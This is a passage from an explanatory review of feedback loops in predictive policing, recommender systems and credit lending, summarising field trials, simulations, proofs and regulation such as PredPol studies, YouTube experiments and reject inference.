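| North Hollywood (adjusted for fewer algorithm days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Officers made nearly twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts'. The algorithm's boxes also had two to three times as many reported crimes, so arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in Foothill. The number of arrests across whole divisions hardly changed. The racial mix of those arrested did not differ significantly between days using the algorithm's boxes and days using the analysts', either within the boxes or across the divisions.

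Two of the three researchers, Jeffrey Brantingham and George Mohler, had a commercial interest in the trial's outcome. According to Isaac, they turned their research into a company, PredPol, in January 2012, while the trial was under way.

The finding on race is also weaker than it sounds, because officers made few arrests in the boxes. In Foothill's boxes, they arrested two Black people on analyst days and nine on algorithm days. In Southwest, which had the most data, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the boxes on analyst days and 76% on algorithm days. By a standard calculation, these figures are compatible with a true share on algorithm days anywhere from 4 percentage points lower to 17 points higher than on analyst days. The analysts are also not a neutral standard. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can show only whether the algorithm changed arrests in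 Los Angeles, not whether those arrests were already biased.

Even a much larger trial of this kind would fail to detect a feedback loop. Each day's crimes entered the division's records whichever map the officers had used, and both the algorithm and the analysts had access to those records. If patrols on an algorithm day led officers to record extra crime on one street, the analyst would see it too and might send officers back there. Over the months, both kinds of map would drift in the same direction, so comparing them would not reveal the drift. To detect it, the researchers would have needed some divisions where patrols did not depend on recent crime records, and enough time for their records to diverge from the others'.

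The loop was probably weak anyway, because the algorithm learned only from crimes that victims often report. Brantingham and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for software that learns from arrests or from offences where officers have more discretion.

Isaac instead compared arrests in the same three divisions before and after PredPol arrived. He reports large increases in the areas with the most past crime, especially for Black residents. But he did not compare these divisions with ones that lacked the software, so his analysis does not settle whether PredPol or something else, such as a citywide change in policing, raised arrests. His figures also appear to contain an error, because he gives identical arrest rates for Black residents of Foothill and North Hollywood, 427 per 100,000 before and 644 after, but reports a rise of 47.5% in one and 55.5% in the other.

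### What happened in real deployments

The Markup's data covers 5.9 million PredPol forecasts, meant to direct officers at 38 American police agencies between 2018 and 2021. In at least 84% of these jurisdictions, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted neighbourhoods than of the jurisdiction as a whole. The company's chief executive responded that people in those neighbourhoods reported more crime. The forecasts alone cannot show how much of the pattern comes from real differences in crime, differences in reporting, or earlier patrols.

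Many officers may not have followed the forecasts, and a forecast that officers ignore cannot affect the next one. In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers responded to fewer than 2% of forecasts, according to records that may be incomplete. In Los Angeles, the police department's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute in most of the predicted locations. Across the 11 departments that gave The Markup arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had made a forecast for that day.

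When officers do follow a predictive map, they may discover very little crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Pittsburgh in which officers made four arrests in 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots, while serious violent crime in those areas fell by a quarter to a third. Deterrence probably affected the crime records there far more than officers' discovery of crimes did.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, measured both effects in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 its police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes PredPol used, which changed the boxes on the officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old boxes but didn't show them to anyone. Jabri could therefore compare boxes officers had received with similar ones they no longer saw.

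In the boxes that officers received, serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes in each shift, or roughly 30%, and it did not seem to move to neighbouring boxes. Calls about gunshots, however, rose by a little more than 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, from a low base. Patrolling officers may have heard shots themselves, or residents may have been more willing to call with police nearby. Traffic incidents, which officers mostly find themselves, also appeared to rise.

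PredPol made its forecasts from both serious crimes and gunshot calls, so the fall in serious crime from patrols would lower a box's predicted risk, while the extra gunshot calls from patrols would raise it. Since the fall was more than five times as large, the loop in this jurisdiction was probably balancing overall, which tends to move patrols around instead of concentrating them in one place. Software that learned only from gunshot calls or traffic stops would have had a reinforcing loop. The benefits were unequal, since arrests for serious violent crime fell among White people in the patrolled boxes but not among Black people.

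Jabri had no data on where patrol cars went, so the estimates show the effect of putting a box on the map. They also do not follow the resulting crime records into the next forecasts. The other field studies here do not trace the full feedback loop either. The field studies show that PredPol targeted neighbourhoods unevenly and that patrols can change the records it learns from. None of them observed a runaway feedback loop in a city's patrols over repeated forecasts, which so far has been observed only in models and simulations.

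### Use and regulation in 2026

Of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup's questions in 2021, 11 had stopped using PredPol. The police chief in Piscataway called it useless, and the police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said it told them what they already knew. The company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, and its engineers went to SoundThinking, an American firm that sells gunshot detectors and its own software for planning patrols. In August 2025, however, the British government announced a crime-forecasting map for England and Wales, which it wants working by 2030.

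The European Union's AI Act is unusual in mentioning feedback loops by name. Article 15 covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they go into use. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The rule was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's main high-risk list.

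That list includes several kinds of police software, but all of it judges people, for example by estimating the risk that someone will reoffend. A program that only ranks places, as PredPol did, may not be covered. It is also unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if engineers retrain it by hand every few months, although its decisions can shape its training data just as much with manual retraining as with nightly automatic updates.

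## Recommender systems that learn from what they chose to show

A recommender system picks a few items, such as videos, songs or products, from a catalogue too large for anyone to search by hand. Users of online platforms mostly choose from what the platform shows them, whereas police officers often ignored PredPol's forecasts. *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that recommendations drive 75% to 95% of consumption on platforms. The platform then trains its next model on what users chose.

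Training a recommender on what it chose to show can create two feedback loops that look much the same in the logs. Suppose a user watches more cooking videos every month. She may like cooking no more than before but see little else, so the data has narrowed. Or she may have come to like cooking more because she saw so much of it. Better sampling can correct the narrow data, but it cannot undo a change in her tastes.

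Jiang and colleagues distinguish these effects using two popular terms. A filter bubble, a phrase from Eli Pariser's 2011 book, is the limited selection a recommender shows a user. An echo chamber is the strengthening of a user's interest or dislike through repeated exposure. Other writers use both terms more loosely, often for any kind of political isolation.

### How the data narrows

When a user has not clicked on an item, it is often unclear from the log whether she disliked it or never saw it. A model that counts every missing click as a dislike will give low scores to items the platform never showed, so the platform will continue not to show them. Researchers call this error "exposure bias".

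Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend popular items more often than users' tastes justify. Collaborative filtering, a standard technique, is prone to this bias because it predicts what a user will like from the choices of users with similar histories. Popular items appear in many histories, so the model has plenty of evidence for recommending them and little for obscure items. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that in simulations the feedback loop makes popular items more popular and unpopular items less so.

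*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple formula for one turn of this loop. Suppose a film site holds 1,000 ratings, and the film behind each rating has been rated by 100 people on average. If users add 100 ratings to recommended films, which have 150 ratings on average, the overall average rises to (1,000 × 100 + 100 × 150)/1,100, or about 104.5. The next model learns from this slightly more popular mix. The formula guarantees a rise only because it assumes that recommended films are always more popular than those in the data.

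Chance can also determine which items become popular. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) cites Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which minor social cues cascaded into arbitrary differences in success. Early luck similarly determines the long-run share of each colour in a Pólya urn.

### Simulations with fixed tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived in every round, and each user consumed exactly one item, never the same one twice. The user chose the item with the highest value of

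n^(−0.8) × P,

where n is the item's place in the recommended list and P is the part of her enjoyment that she could foresee. An item in tenth place therefore had to look more than six times as appealing as the item in first place before she would pick it.

The researchers tested four common recommendation methods. One ranked items by popularity, one matched items' attributes to the user's, and one followed the choices of the user's social contacts. The fourth, matrix factorisation, is a form of collaborative filtering that summarises each user and item in a short list of numbers. For comparison, they also ran a random order and an ideal order based on each user's true enjoyment. In one version, the recommender trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for another 50. In the other, it began training after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90.

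Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one had consumed. Two users with 50 items each and 20 in common would score 20/80, or 0.25. Users with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers subtracted the score the same pair would have had under the ideal order.

With a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than their tastes warranted, then returned to the ideal level of similarity. With repeated training, every method except random order made users too alike, and the excess kept growing. This happened both in pairs of users with similar tastes and in random pairs. In the random pairs, ranking by popularity had the largest effect and matching attributes the smallest.

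The extra similarity brought no corresponding gain in enjoyment. Users whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's tended to get the least enjoyment relative to the ideal order. Chaney and colleagues suggest that the model summarises these users' tastes badly. The correlation does not prove that becoming more similar caused the loss, since unusual users may get poor recommendations for other reasons. The recommenders also had little chance to help, because users could foresee 98% of their enjoyment on average. Recommendations gave them almost no new information and influenced them mainly through the order of the list.

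In a preliminary test, weighting the training data to correct for earlier recommendations both raised enjoyment and reduced the excess similarity. One would expect both effects if tastes are fixed and the problem comes from the data.

Mansoury and colleagues started with about a million real ratings that 6,040 people had given to 3,706 films on the website MovieLens. They ran three recommenders for 20 rounds, retraining on the enlarged data each time. The recommended films became more popular on average, and a smaller share of the catalogue appeared in anyone's recommendations. Each user's mix of genres also moved steadily away from its starting point.

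Women had given only about a quarter of the ratings, and their profiles changed more than men's. Women's profiles moved towards the original mix of the whole population, which men's ratings dominated, and the difference between the two groups shrank sharply.

In the simulation, however, the probability that a user accepted a film depended only on its place in the list, and the rating depended on the user's and the film's past averages plus some noise. A user who had watched only horror films was as likely as anyone else to accept a romance at the top of the list. Mansoury and colleagues say that the recorded tastes changed, not the users' real ones. Their result is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because it shows how far the record can drift when users take whatever comes first.

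Later simulations disagree about whether recommenders narrow each person's choices. A shop that recommends the same bestseller in each of ten genres may broaden every customer's reading while making their reading more alike. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found this pattern with Amazon purchase data. Individual diversity rose while collective diversity fell and demand became concentrated on a few products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports that individual diversity fell over time for every recommender and dataset tested, as long as users' reliance on recommendations stayed constant. The degree of reliance mainly changed how diverse users' choices were when the decline began. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from whether researchers compare groups of users or track changes over time.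 People who use recommendations more can have more varied habits than people who use them less, even while both groups' habits are narrowing.

### When exposure changes tastes

Jiang and colleagues dropped the assumption that tastes are fixed. In their model, a user's interest in item a at step t is a number μₜ(a), which is positive if she likes the item and negative if she dislikes it. To measure how far she has moved, they take the change in each interest since the start, square the changes, add them up and take the square root. This distance is written ‖μₜ − μ₀‖. Weak degeneracy, in which the distance passes any bound but may shrink again, means that, with probability 1,

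lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞.

Strong degeneracy means that the ordinary limit is infinite.

Their two main theorems concern a single item that the platform shows over and over without end. Each showing changes the interest by a partly random step:

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + f(μₜ, ξₜ),

where the ξₜ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Write F(μ, x) for the probability that the step is at most x when the current interest is μ.

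Theorem 1 gives conditions for weak degeneracy. F must be continuous at (μ, 0) for every μ, which among other things rules out a positive chance that the interest stays exactly the same. There must also be a threshold μ° such that F(μ, 0) < 1 whenever μ ≥ μ°, and F(μ, 0) > 0 whenever μ ≤ μ°. This means that showing an item always has some chance of raising an interest at or above the threshold, and some chance of lowering one at or below it.

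Inside a range such as −10 to 10, each showing has at least some fixed chance of moving the interest outward by at least some fixed amount, and enough of these steps in a row will carry it out of the range. Such a run may be very unlikely, but with endless showings it happens sooner or later. The same argument applies to any range, which proves that the interest doesn't stay within any bound forever.

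Theorem 2 states that the process is strongly degenerate if two further conditions hold. No step may be larger than some constant c, and for some ε > 0, the average step must be greater than ε once the interest is high enough and less than −ε once it is low enough. The interest then tends to plus or minus infinity with probability 1, because beyond a certain point the average outward step outweighs the random variation.

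The simplest example has no randomness:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b.

This is the same equation as in Hardt's analysis of retraining, with 1 + k in place of β, but it describes a person's interest instead of a model's prediction. If k is between −2 and 0, the interest settles at −b/k. If k is positive, it grows exponentially unless it starts at that balance point. The sign of k can determine whether repeated exposure builds or erodes interest, even when the effect of a single showing is too small to notice. With b = 0 and k = 0.01, each showing raises the interest by 1%, and 500 showings multiply it by 1.01^500, or about 145. With k = −0.01, less than 1% of the interest remains after 500 showings.

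### Which recommenders push hardest

To compare recommenders, Jiang and colleagues simulated one user and 100 items. At each of 5,000 steps, the recommender showed the user five items. The user clicked on each with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the user's interest in the item, so the probability was 50% for an interest of 0 and 99.3% for an interest of 5. The interest rose by the item's step size δ after a click and fell by δ if the user saw the item but didn't click. The step sizes were random, between −0.01 and 0.01, and the starting interests lay between −1 and 1. The researchers averaged the speed of the drift over 30 runs. In separate runs of 10,000 steps, they let the pool of items grow. The table lists the recommenders from fastest to slowest drift.

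| Recommender | How it picks five items | Growth of the pool that stopped the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Takes the largest step sizes, which it knows | None of those tested |
| Oracle | Takes the highest current interests, which it knows exactly | None of those tested |
| Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item at random and takes the highest | Five new items per step |
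| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Adds a bonus to the click rates of items it has shown less often and takes the highest totals | From 100 to 600 items over the run, though a slight drift remained |
| Random | Picks items at random | From 100 to 600 items over the run |

With a fixed pool, every recommender except the random one soon concentrated on five items. Only the Optimal Oracle chose items for their effect on the user's tastes, which it could do because the researchers had given it the step sizes. The ordinary Oracle served her current favourites, and her clicks on them strengthened those preferences.

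Exploration normally slows the drift by spreading showings over more items, but a little of it can speed the drift up. Suppose a user starts with an interest of 0.9 in chess and 0.4 in poker, and each click adds 0.002 to the first and 0.009 to the second. A recommender that always serves the current favourite will never show poker, and after 5,000 clicks her interest in chess will be 10.9. If random noise makes the recommender try poker often enough for it to overtake chess, her interest in poker could pass 40 in the same time. When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the Oracle's estimates, the drift became faster than with no noise, then slowed as they added more.

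Exploration also cannot stop the drift in a fixed pool, because even a random recommender will show at least one item infinitely many times. A growing pool can stop it if the platform limits how often it repeats each item. If five new items arrive at every step, the platform can show five items a step and never repeat one. If only one arrives, it can limit each item to five showings, which would change no interest by more than 0.05. New items alone are not enough. Both Oracles still drifted because they kept showing the same kind of favourites.

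A steady supply of new items prevents degeneration only if a user's interest in each item is separate. If watching one poker video increases a user's interest in all poker videos, the relevant pool is the list of topics, which grows much more slowly than the thousands of videos added to a large platform every day. Jiang and colleagues' theorems cover this case because they allow "items" to be categories.

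### Is unlimited interest believable?

A real person's interest in poker is finite, and in the simulation, higher interest soon makes little difference to behaviour. A user whose interest is 5 already clicks 99.3% of the time. If her interest rises to 50, her distance from her starting point grows tenfold, but she clicks hardly more often.

Jiang and colleagues show that the theorems still hold if interest has a floor and a ceiling. One can stretch the scale so that the ceiling lies at infinity, and interest that grows without limit on the stretched scale then approaches the ceiling on the original one. Strong degeneracy then means that a user ends up with almost total interest in an item or almost none, which is more plausible than unlimited interest.

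A system can be weakly degenerate even if a user's interest never grows large in practice. About half the simulated items have a negative step size, so a click lowers the user's interest and a showing without a click raises it. Jiang and colleagues write that, by Theorem 2, interest in every item goes to infinity, but these items don't meet the theorem's condition on the average step, because their average step is back towards zero. They meet only the conditions of Theorem 1. By a rough calculation, interest in an item with δ = −0.01 eventually fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1. It will exceed any bound given unlimited time, but reaching 1 would take longer than a user's lifetime.

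A central question is whether repeated exposure usually strengthens an interest or weakens it. Chaney and colleagues assumed that a second viewing of the same item is worth less than the first, which is plausible for a film but perhaps less so for a song or a political cause. Jiang and colleagues assumed that interests are independent, although time spent on poker videos leaves less time for chess. They acknowledge that interests can't be observed directly, so studies of real users need a reliable proxy for them. Clicks are a poor proxy because they also depend on what the platform showed.

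### What experiments on YouTube and short-video platforms found

Yu and colleagues measured both halves of the loop on YouTube, using a browser extension that recorded what the site recommended to volunteers and what they watched over four weeks. In weeks two and three, the extension also changed the viewing history that YouTube used for one randomly chosen group by playing news videos in a background tab every ten minutes. The analysis covers 1,188 frequent users.

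In that group, news rose from 7.9% of recommendations in the first week to 16.4% during the treatment. Users also watched about one more news video per active day than the control group. A week after the background videos stopped, news made up 19% of recommendations, and users were still watching an extra news video every four active days. Showing another group a banner about the benefits of news had no detectable effect.

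On YouTube, recommendations affected viewing much more than viewing affected recommendations. A one-percentage-point rise in the share of news among recommendations raised the share people watched by 0.16 points, while a one-point rise in viewing raised the next day's recommendations by only 0.02 points. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of the loop's strength, with each extra point of news recommendations adding about 0.003 points the next day. In the simple retraining equation, a loop settles if its strength is below 1. YouTube's recommendations clearly depend on more than one day of viewing, but even if each day's viewing raised recommendations by the same amount for 30 days, the total strength would be only about 0.1.

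This estimate covers only news, which most YouTube users watch little of, and only the loop through each person's own history. It leaves out any changes in the shared model that YouTube trains on everyone's behaviour, which a four-week study of volunteers could not isolate.

A larger experiment gives evidence of exposure bias in practice. Luo and colleagues studied a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For a week in 2022, the platform raised the scores of clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. to a randomly chosen 10% of users, and ended for each user once one of the clips appeared in their feed. The researchers followed 100,000 users from this group and 100,000 users outside it.

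The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Night-time use was nearly 15% higher in the treated group that week, although only 18% of that group received a clip. Eight weeks later it was still 3.6% higher. Over those eight weeks, games rose from 3.92% to about 4.07% of recommended videos, while the shares of news and books fell slightly.

Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. The platform had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users who would have enjoyed them, so it had little data that could reveal the mistake. The boosted clip produced that data, and the recommender adjusted. This explanation fits the lasting change in the feed and the lack of any effect on live streams, which are handled by a different system. But the researchers could not observe the model itself, so other explanations remain possible. For example, the platform ranks videos partly by time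 of day, so people who stayed up later may have received a different mix for that reason. The researchers also expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates followed that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

Of the experiments described here, this one is the best for studying a loop over time, because it followed users for two months after a brief disturbance. A runaway loop should have widened the gap between the groups, but the gap shrank, which suggests that the loop settles. However, the platform trains its recommender on data from all users, so some of the change may have spread to the untreated group. The gap could then shrink even if the effect on the whole platform did not.

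Audits use automated accounts instead of people, so researchers fully control what each account watches. In *PersonaAct* (2026), simulated users with fresh accounts on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, received a less varied selection as they continued to watch. Some narrowing is inevitable, since a recommender with no data on a new user has to begin with a broad mix. When the simulated users tried to leave their established interests, some of the old categories remained in their feeds. By contrast, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit in which YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting an extremist viewing history once the account switched to moderate videos. Such audits can measure how a trained recommender responds to one account's history. They cannot detect changes in human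 tastes, because the accounts are automated, or a feedback loop through retraining, because a few accounts hardly affect the training data.

### Did the users change?

Narrower recommendations matter most if they change people, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Liu and colleagues built a copy of the YouTube interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants. In three of them, people started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from the recommendations. For some participants, three of every four recommended videos took the same side as the one they had just watched, while for others the recommendations were split evenly between the two sides. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned participants sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

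Liu and colleagues found that slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. This is good evidence that a single evening of biased recommendations does not radicalise most viewers. It is not evidence about a training loop, because the recommendations came from a fixed network that did not learn from participants. Participants watched for 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small, vulnerable groups. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, also warned that academic experiments can detect effects only above a certain size.

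Yu and colleagues also found no effect on attitudes in their month-long experiment, although the treated group watched far more news. The researchers tested for effects on political participation, the accuracy of beliefs, polarisation and support for democratic norms.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did find a change. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users of X, formerly Twitter, to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, assigned at random. The chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts in time order. The final sample had 4,965 people, about three-quarters of whom had been using the algorithmic feed before the study.

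Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes.

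The difference probably comes from the accounts users follow. Those who switched to the algorithm were more likely to start following conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed in their feeds even after a return to chronological order. Following an account under one recommender thus affects what the user sees later, creating a feedback loop that does not require retraining. This persistence could also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one during the 2020 American election, found no effect on political attitudes. But the people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure, which could account for part of the asymmetry.

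The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents and from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats. If it had only reinforced existing views, Democrats would have seen fewer conservative posts, so the effect was not mainly a filter bubble. The algorithm did, however, favour political activists from the user's own side.

Seven weeks is long enough to detect a feedback loop through the accounts users follow. The study could not detect a loop through retraining, because everyone on the algorithmic feed used the same recommender, which was learning from all of X's users throughout.

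### Why ordinary experiments can miss a slow loop

Platforms usually compare recommenders with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions. Both versions generally train on the combined data of all users, so each version's performance depends partly on data that the other collected. Brennan, Lin and Peng (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They confirmed that it affects results in a large test on a global recommender system.

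*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) gives the example of a new recommender version that shows more recently published videos. When its users click on some of them, the clicks enter the shared training data, and the old version learns to recommend the same videos. The difference between the two groups of users shrinks even though the new version has changed what everyone sees. The Los Angeles trial of PredPol had the same weakness.

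The problem is worse for a loop that narrows recommendations over months. If retraining on shared data made every user's feed 10% less varied in a year, the test would show no difference between the groups.

Brennan and colleagues tested several designs that reduce this bias. In a data-diverted experiment, each version trains only on data from its own users, so the versions can diverge. To detect slow narrowing, a platform could retrain one version on its own users' ordinary clicks and another on data that includes some randomly chosen recommendations, then run both for months. None of the experiments described above did this. Each model would learn from less data, however, and might recommend worse items for that reason alone. Separating the training data may also not be enough if both groups use one catalogue, because views from one group can make a video look popular to the other. Brennan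 and colleagues therefore also tried dividing the catalogue along with the users.

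## Lenders that see repayment only from the people they approve

A lender can find out that it wrongly turned someone down only by lending them money, whereas a video platform can test a wrongly buried video the next day with almost nothing to lose. Lending is the standard example of selective labels, in which a decision-maker sees outcomes only for the cases it accepted.

A lender may have no repayment data for most of its applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 records of LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub rejected 337,277 of 390,644 applications (86%), and the records cannot show how many of those applicants would have repaid. Outside auditors also lack repayment data for rejected applicants. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examines an online lender with fully automated decisions, using repayment data for 79,251 loans, all to people the lender had approved.

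### Why wrong rejections last

Suppose a lender breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay, so it approves anyone whose estimated chance of repayment is at least 80%. One group of applicants would repay 85% of the time, but the model estimates 75%. The lender rejects them all, so it gets no repayment records that could correct the estimate in the next model. Another group would repay 75% of the time, but the model estimates 85%. The lender approves them, and 1,000 loans produce about 250 defaults instead of the expected 150. The next model lowers its estimate, and the lender stops lending to them.

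Although a lender sees when borrowers it approved default, it can't tell which of the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Bing's click model had a similar imbalance because ads that it underrated were shown less often, which left less data to correct the error.

Bad luck alone can cause a lasting error. If the lender's first estimate for the 85% group rests on 20 loans, there is a 17% chance that five or more default, which puts the estimate at 75% or lower. Out of 100 such groups, about 17 would lose access to loans. Lending to the other 83 would not correct the estimates for these 17, which would stay too low but not fall further.

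Most models fit one curve to all past borrowers instead of treating each group separately. They extend that curve to people who have never borrowed, so new repayment data can change their predictions for rejected applicants too. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, tested this approach with FICO scores, the most common American credit scores. They simulated a new bank that needed 70% of its borrowers to repay. The bank first lent to everyone above a chosen score, then fitted a standard S-shaped curve to the repayment data and used it for later decisions. If the first cutoff was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the later decisions were almost worthless, however much data the bank had collected. A lower first cutoff could lead to nearly ideal decisions.

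Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that a lender that starts out too strict will never reach the best policy if no update approves anyone the previous version would have rejected. Some learning algorithms change only in response to errors on their training data, so they meet this condition when they make none. If a lender were so strict that all its borrowers repaid, such an algorithm would have no errors to correct. Real lenders have defaults, so their cutoffs can move in either direction, and the theorem does not show that they must get stuck.

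Hospitals have a version of the problem that can be worse. A laboratory test reveals an illness only in patients whom doctors decide to test, and researchers often count everyone else as healthy. The data are then wrong about untested patients who are ill, whereas a lender's data only lack outcomes for the applicants it rejected. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) cites evidence that doctors test women too rarely for cardiovascular disease. Suppose that 20% of men and 20% of women have a condition, and that doctors test half the men and a quarter of the women, chosen without regard to symptoms. The records will show the condition in 10% of men and 5% of women, and a model trained on them may recommend fewer tests for women.

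### A proof with two kinds of applicant

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, proved that retraining on approved cases alone can take a model as far from the right one as its range of parameters allows. Their example has only two kinds of applicant. A feature x equals 1 for 10% of applicants and −1 for the other 90%, and everyone would repay. The model has a single parameter θ, which can take any value from 0 to some maximum B, and it predicts repayment with probability

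1/(1 + e^(−θx)).

The lender approves anyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%.

If the lender could see every outcome, retraining would choose θ = 0. Raising θ improves the prediction for the 10% but worsens it for the 90%, and the second effect is always larger. At θ = 0 the model predicts 50% for everyone, so the lender approves everyone.

Suppose the lender starts with a θ slightly above 0. The model gives applicants with x = −1 just under a 50% chance of repaying, so the lender rejects them. It then sees outcomes only for applicants with x = 1, who all repay, and the highest allowed θ, B, fits those outcomes best. One round of retraining therefore moves θ to B, and further rounds leave it there. If B is 5, the model gives the 10% of applicants who have x = 1 a 99.3% chance of repaying and the 90% who have x = −1 a 0.7% chance, although all of them would repay.

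Nobody's behaviour changes in this example, so the error comes entirely from missing outcomes. Much of the theory of when retraining settles on a stable model assumes that the developer sees everyone's outcomes, so its guarantees do not apply to a lender that retrains only on approved applicants.

The example is artificial because its model cannot express the fact that everyone repays. Even the best version of the model predicts a 50% chance of repayment. The proof rules out a general guarantee for retraining on approved cases, but it does not show how far a reasonable credit model would drift.

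### Training for the worst case

The lender has no repayment records for rejected applicants, but it does have their application forms. Valdrighi and colleagues use those forms to reduce the harm caused by the missing records. For each rejected applicant, the lender sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of repayment. It then trains the next model on the real outcomes of approved applicants and, for each rejected applicant, on approximately the largest average loss that the limits allow.

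They proved a bound on how far this model can be from the one that full data would have produced in the same round. For a standard credit model, the bound is proportional to the share of applicants rejected multiplied by the average gap between those applicants' upper and lower limits. Limits of 0% and 100% are always valid, but they make the bound wide.

A lender can narrow the limits if it knows that similar applicants repay at similar rates. Suppose applicants with a score of 650 repay 80% of the time, and the repayment rate changes by at most one percentage point for every five points of score. Then applicants with a score of 600 repay between 70% and 90% of the time.

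The researchers tested this method in a simulated lending market based on FICO data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds and loans that changed borrowers' later scores. The average gap between the upper and lower limits for rejected applicants soon fell to about 10 percentage points and ended near 8. Of the methods tested, this method came closest to the model that retraining on everyone's outcomes would have produced, and it did better than retraining on approved applicants alone.

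In the main experiment, however, the simulated lender knew how quickly repayment rates could change with the score. A real lender that uses a fixed cutoff cannot learn this from approved applicants, because repayment might fall much faster just below the cutoff. When the researchers gave the method a figure 50% too high, its distance from the full-data model rose from 0.21 to 0.28, but its average loss did not visibly change. A figure 50% too low reduced the distance to 0.16, but the guarantee no longer applied. In another test, they estimated the figure from a few randomly approved applicants, so the method may still need some loans that the model would have refused.

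### Guessing what rejected applicants would have done

Credit analysts have long tried to fill in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants without making extra loans. In a method called reject inference, they estimate those outcomes and add them to the training data. The crudest version counts every rejected applicant as a defaulter. Other versions use a model trained on approved applicants to label the rejected ones, then train a new model on both groups.

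The old model's mistakes can become training data. A similar circularity can affect checks on past decisions. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, applied a model trained on approved applicants to 264 rejected ones. It took their risk scores as evidence that bank statements can identify high-risk applicants and that the rejections had not been arbitrary. But none of the 264 had a repayment record, so the comparison can show whether the scores match the earlier decisions but not whether either was right.

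*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) had much better evidence. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have rejected. The researchers could therefore train models on the usual incomplete data and test them on a sample that represented all applicants.

They also developed a more cautious form of reject inference, called bias-aware self-learning. It sets aside the rejected applicants who differ most from approved ones, because the model's predictions for them are unreliable, and those who differ least, because they add little information. A simple model then labels only the remaining applicants for whom its predictions are most confident, and a more powerful model trains on the enlarged dataset. The table gives the default rate among the applicants each final model would approve,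 averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | Defaults among those the model would approve |
|---|---|
| Count them all as defaulters | 31.4% |
| Label them by their credit bureau scores | 25.1% |
| Label them with the old model and a fixed cutoff | 24.6% |
| Leave them out | 23.9% |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to approved applicants who resemble the whole population | 23.5% |
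| Bias-aware self-learning | 22.1% |

Several common reject inference methods did worse than ignoring rejected applicants, and the best reduced defaults by less than two percentage points. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that reject inference has modest potential. Weighting helped a little but, as with the patrols, it cannot make up for kinds of cases that never appear in the data.

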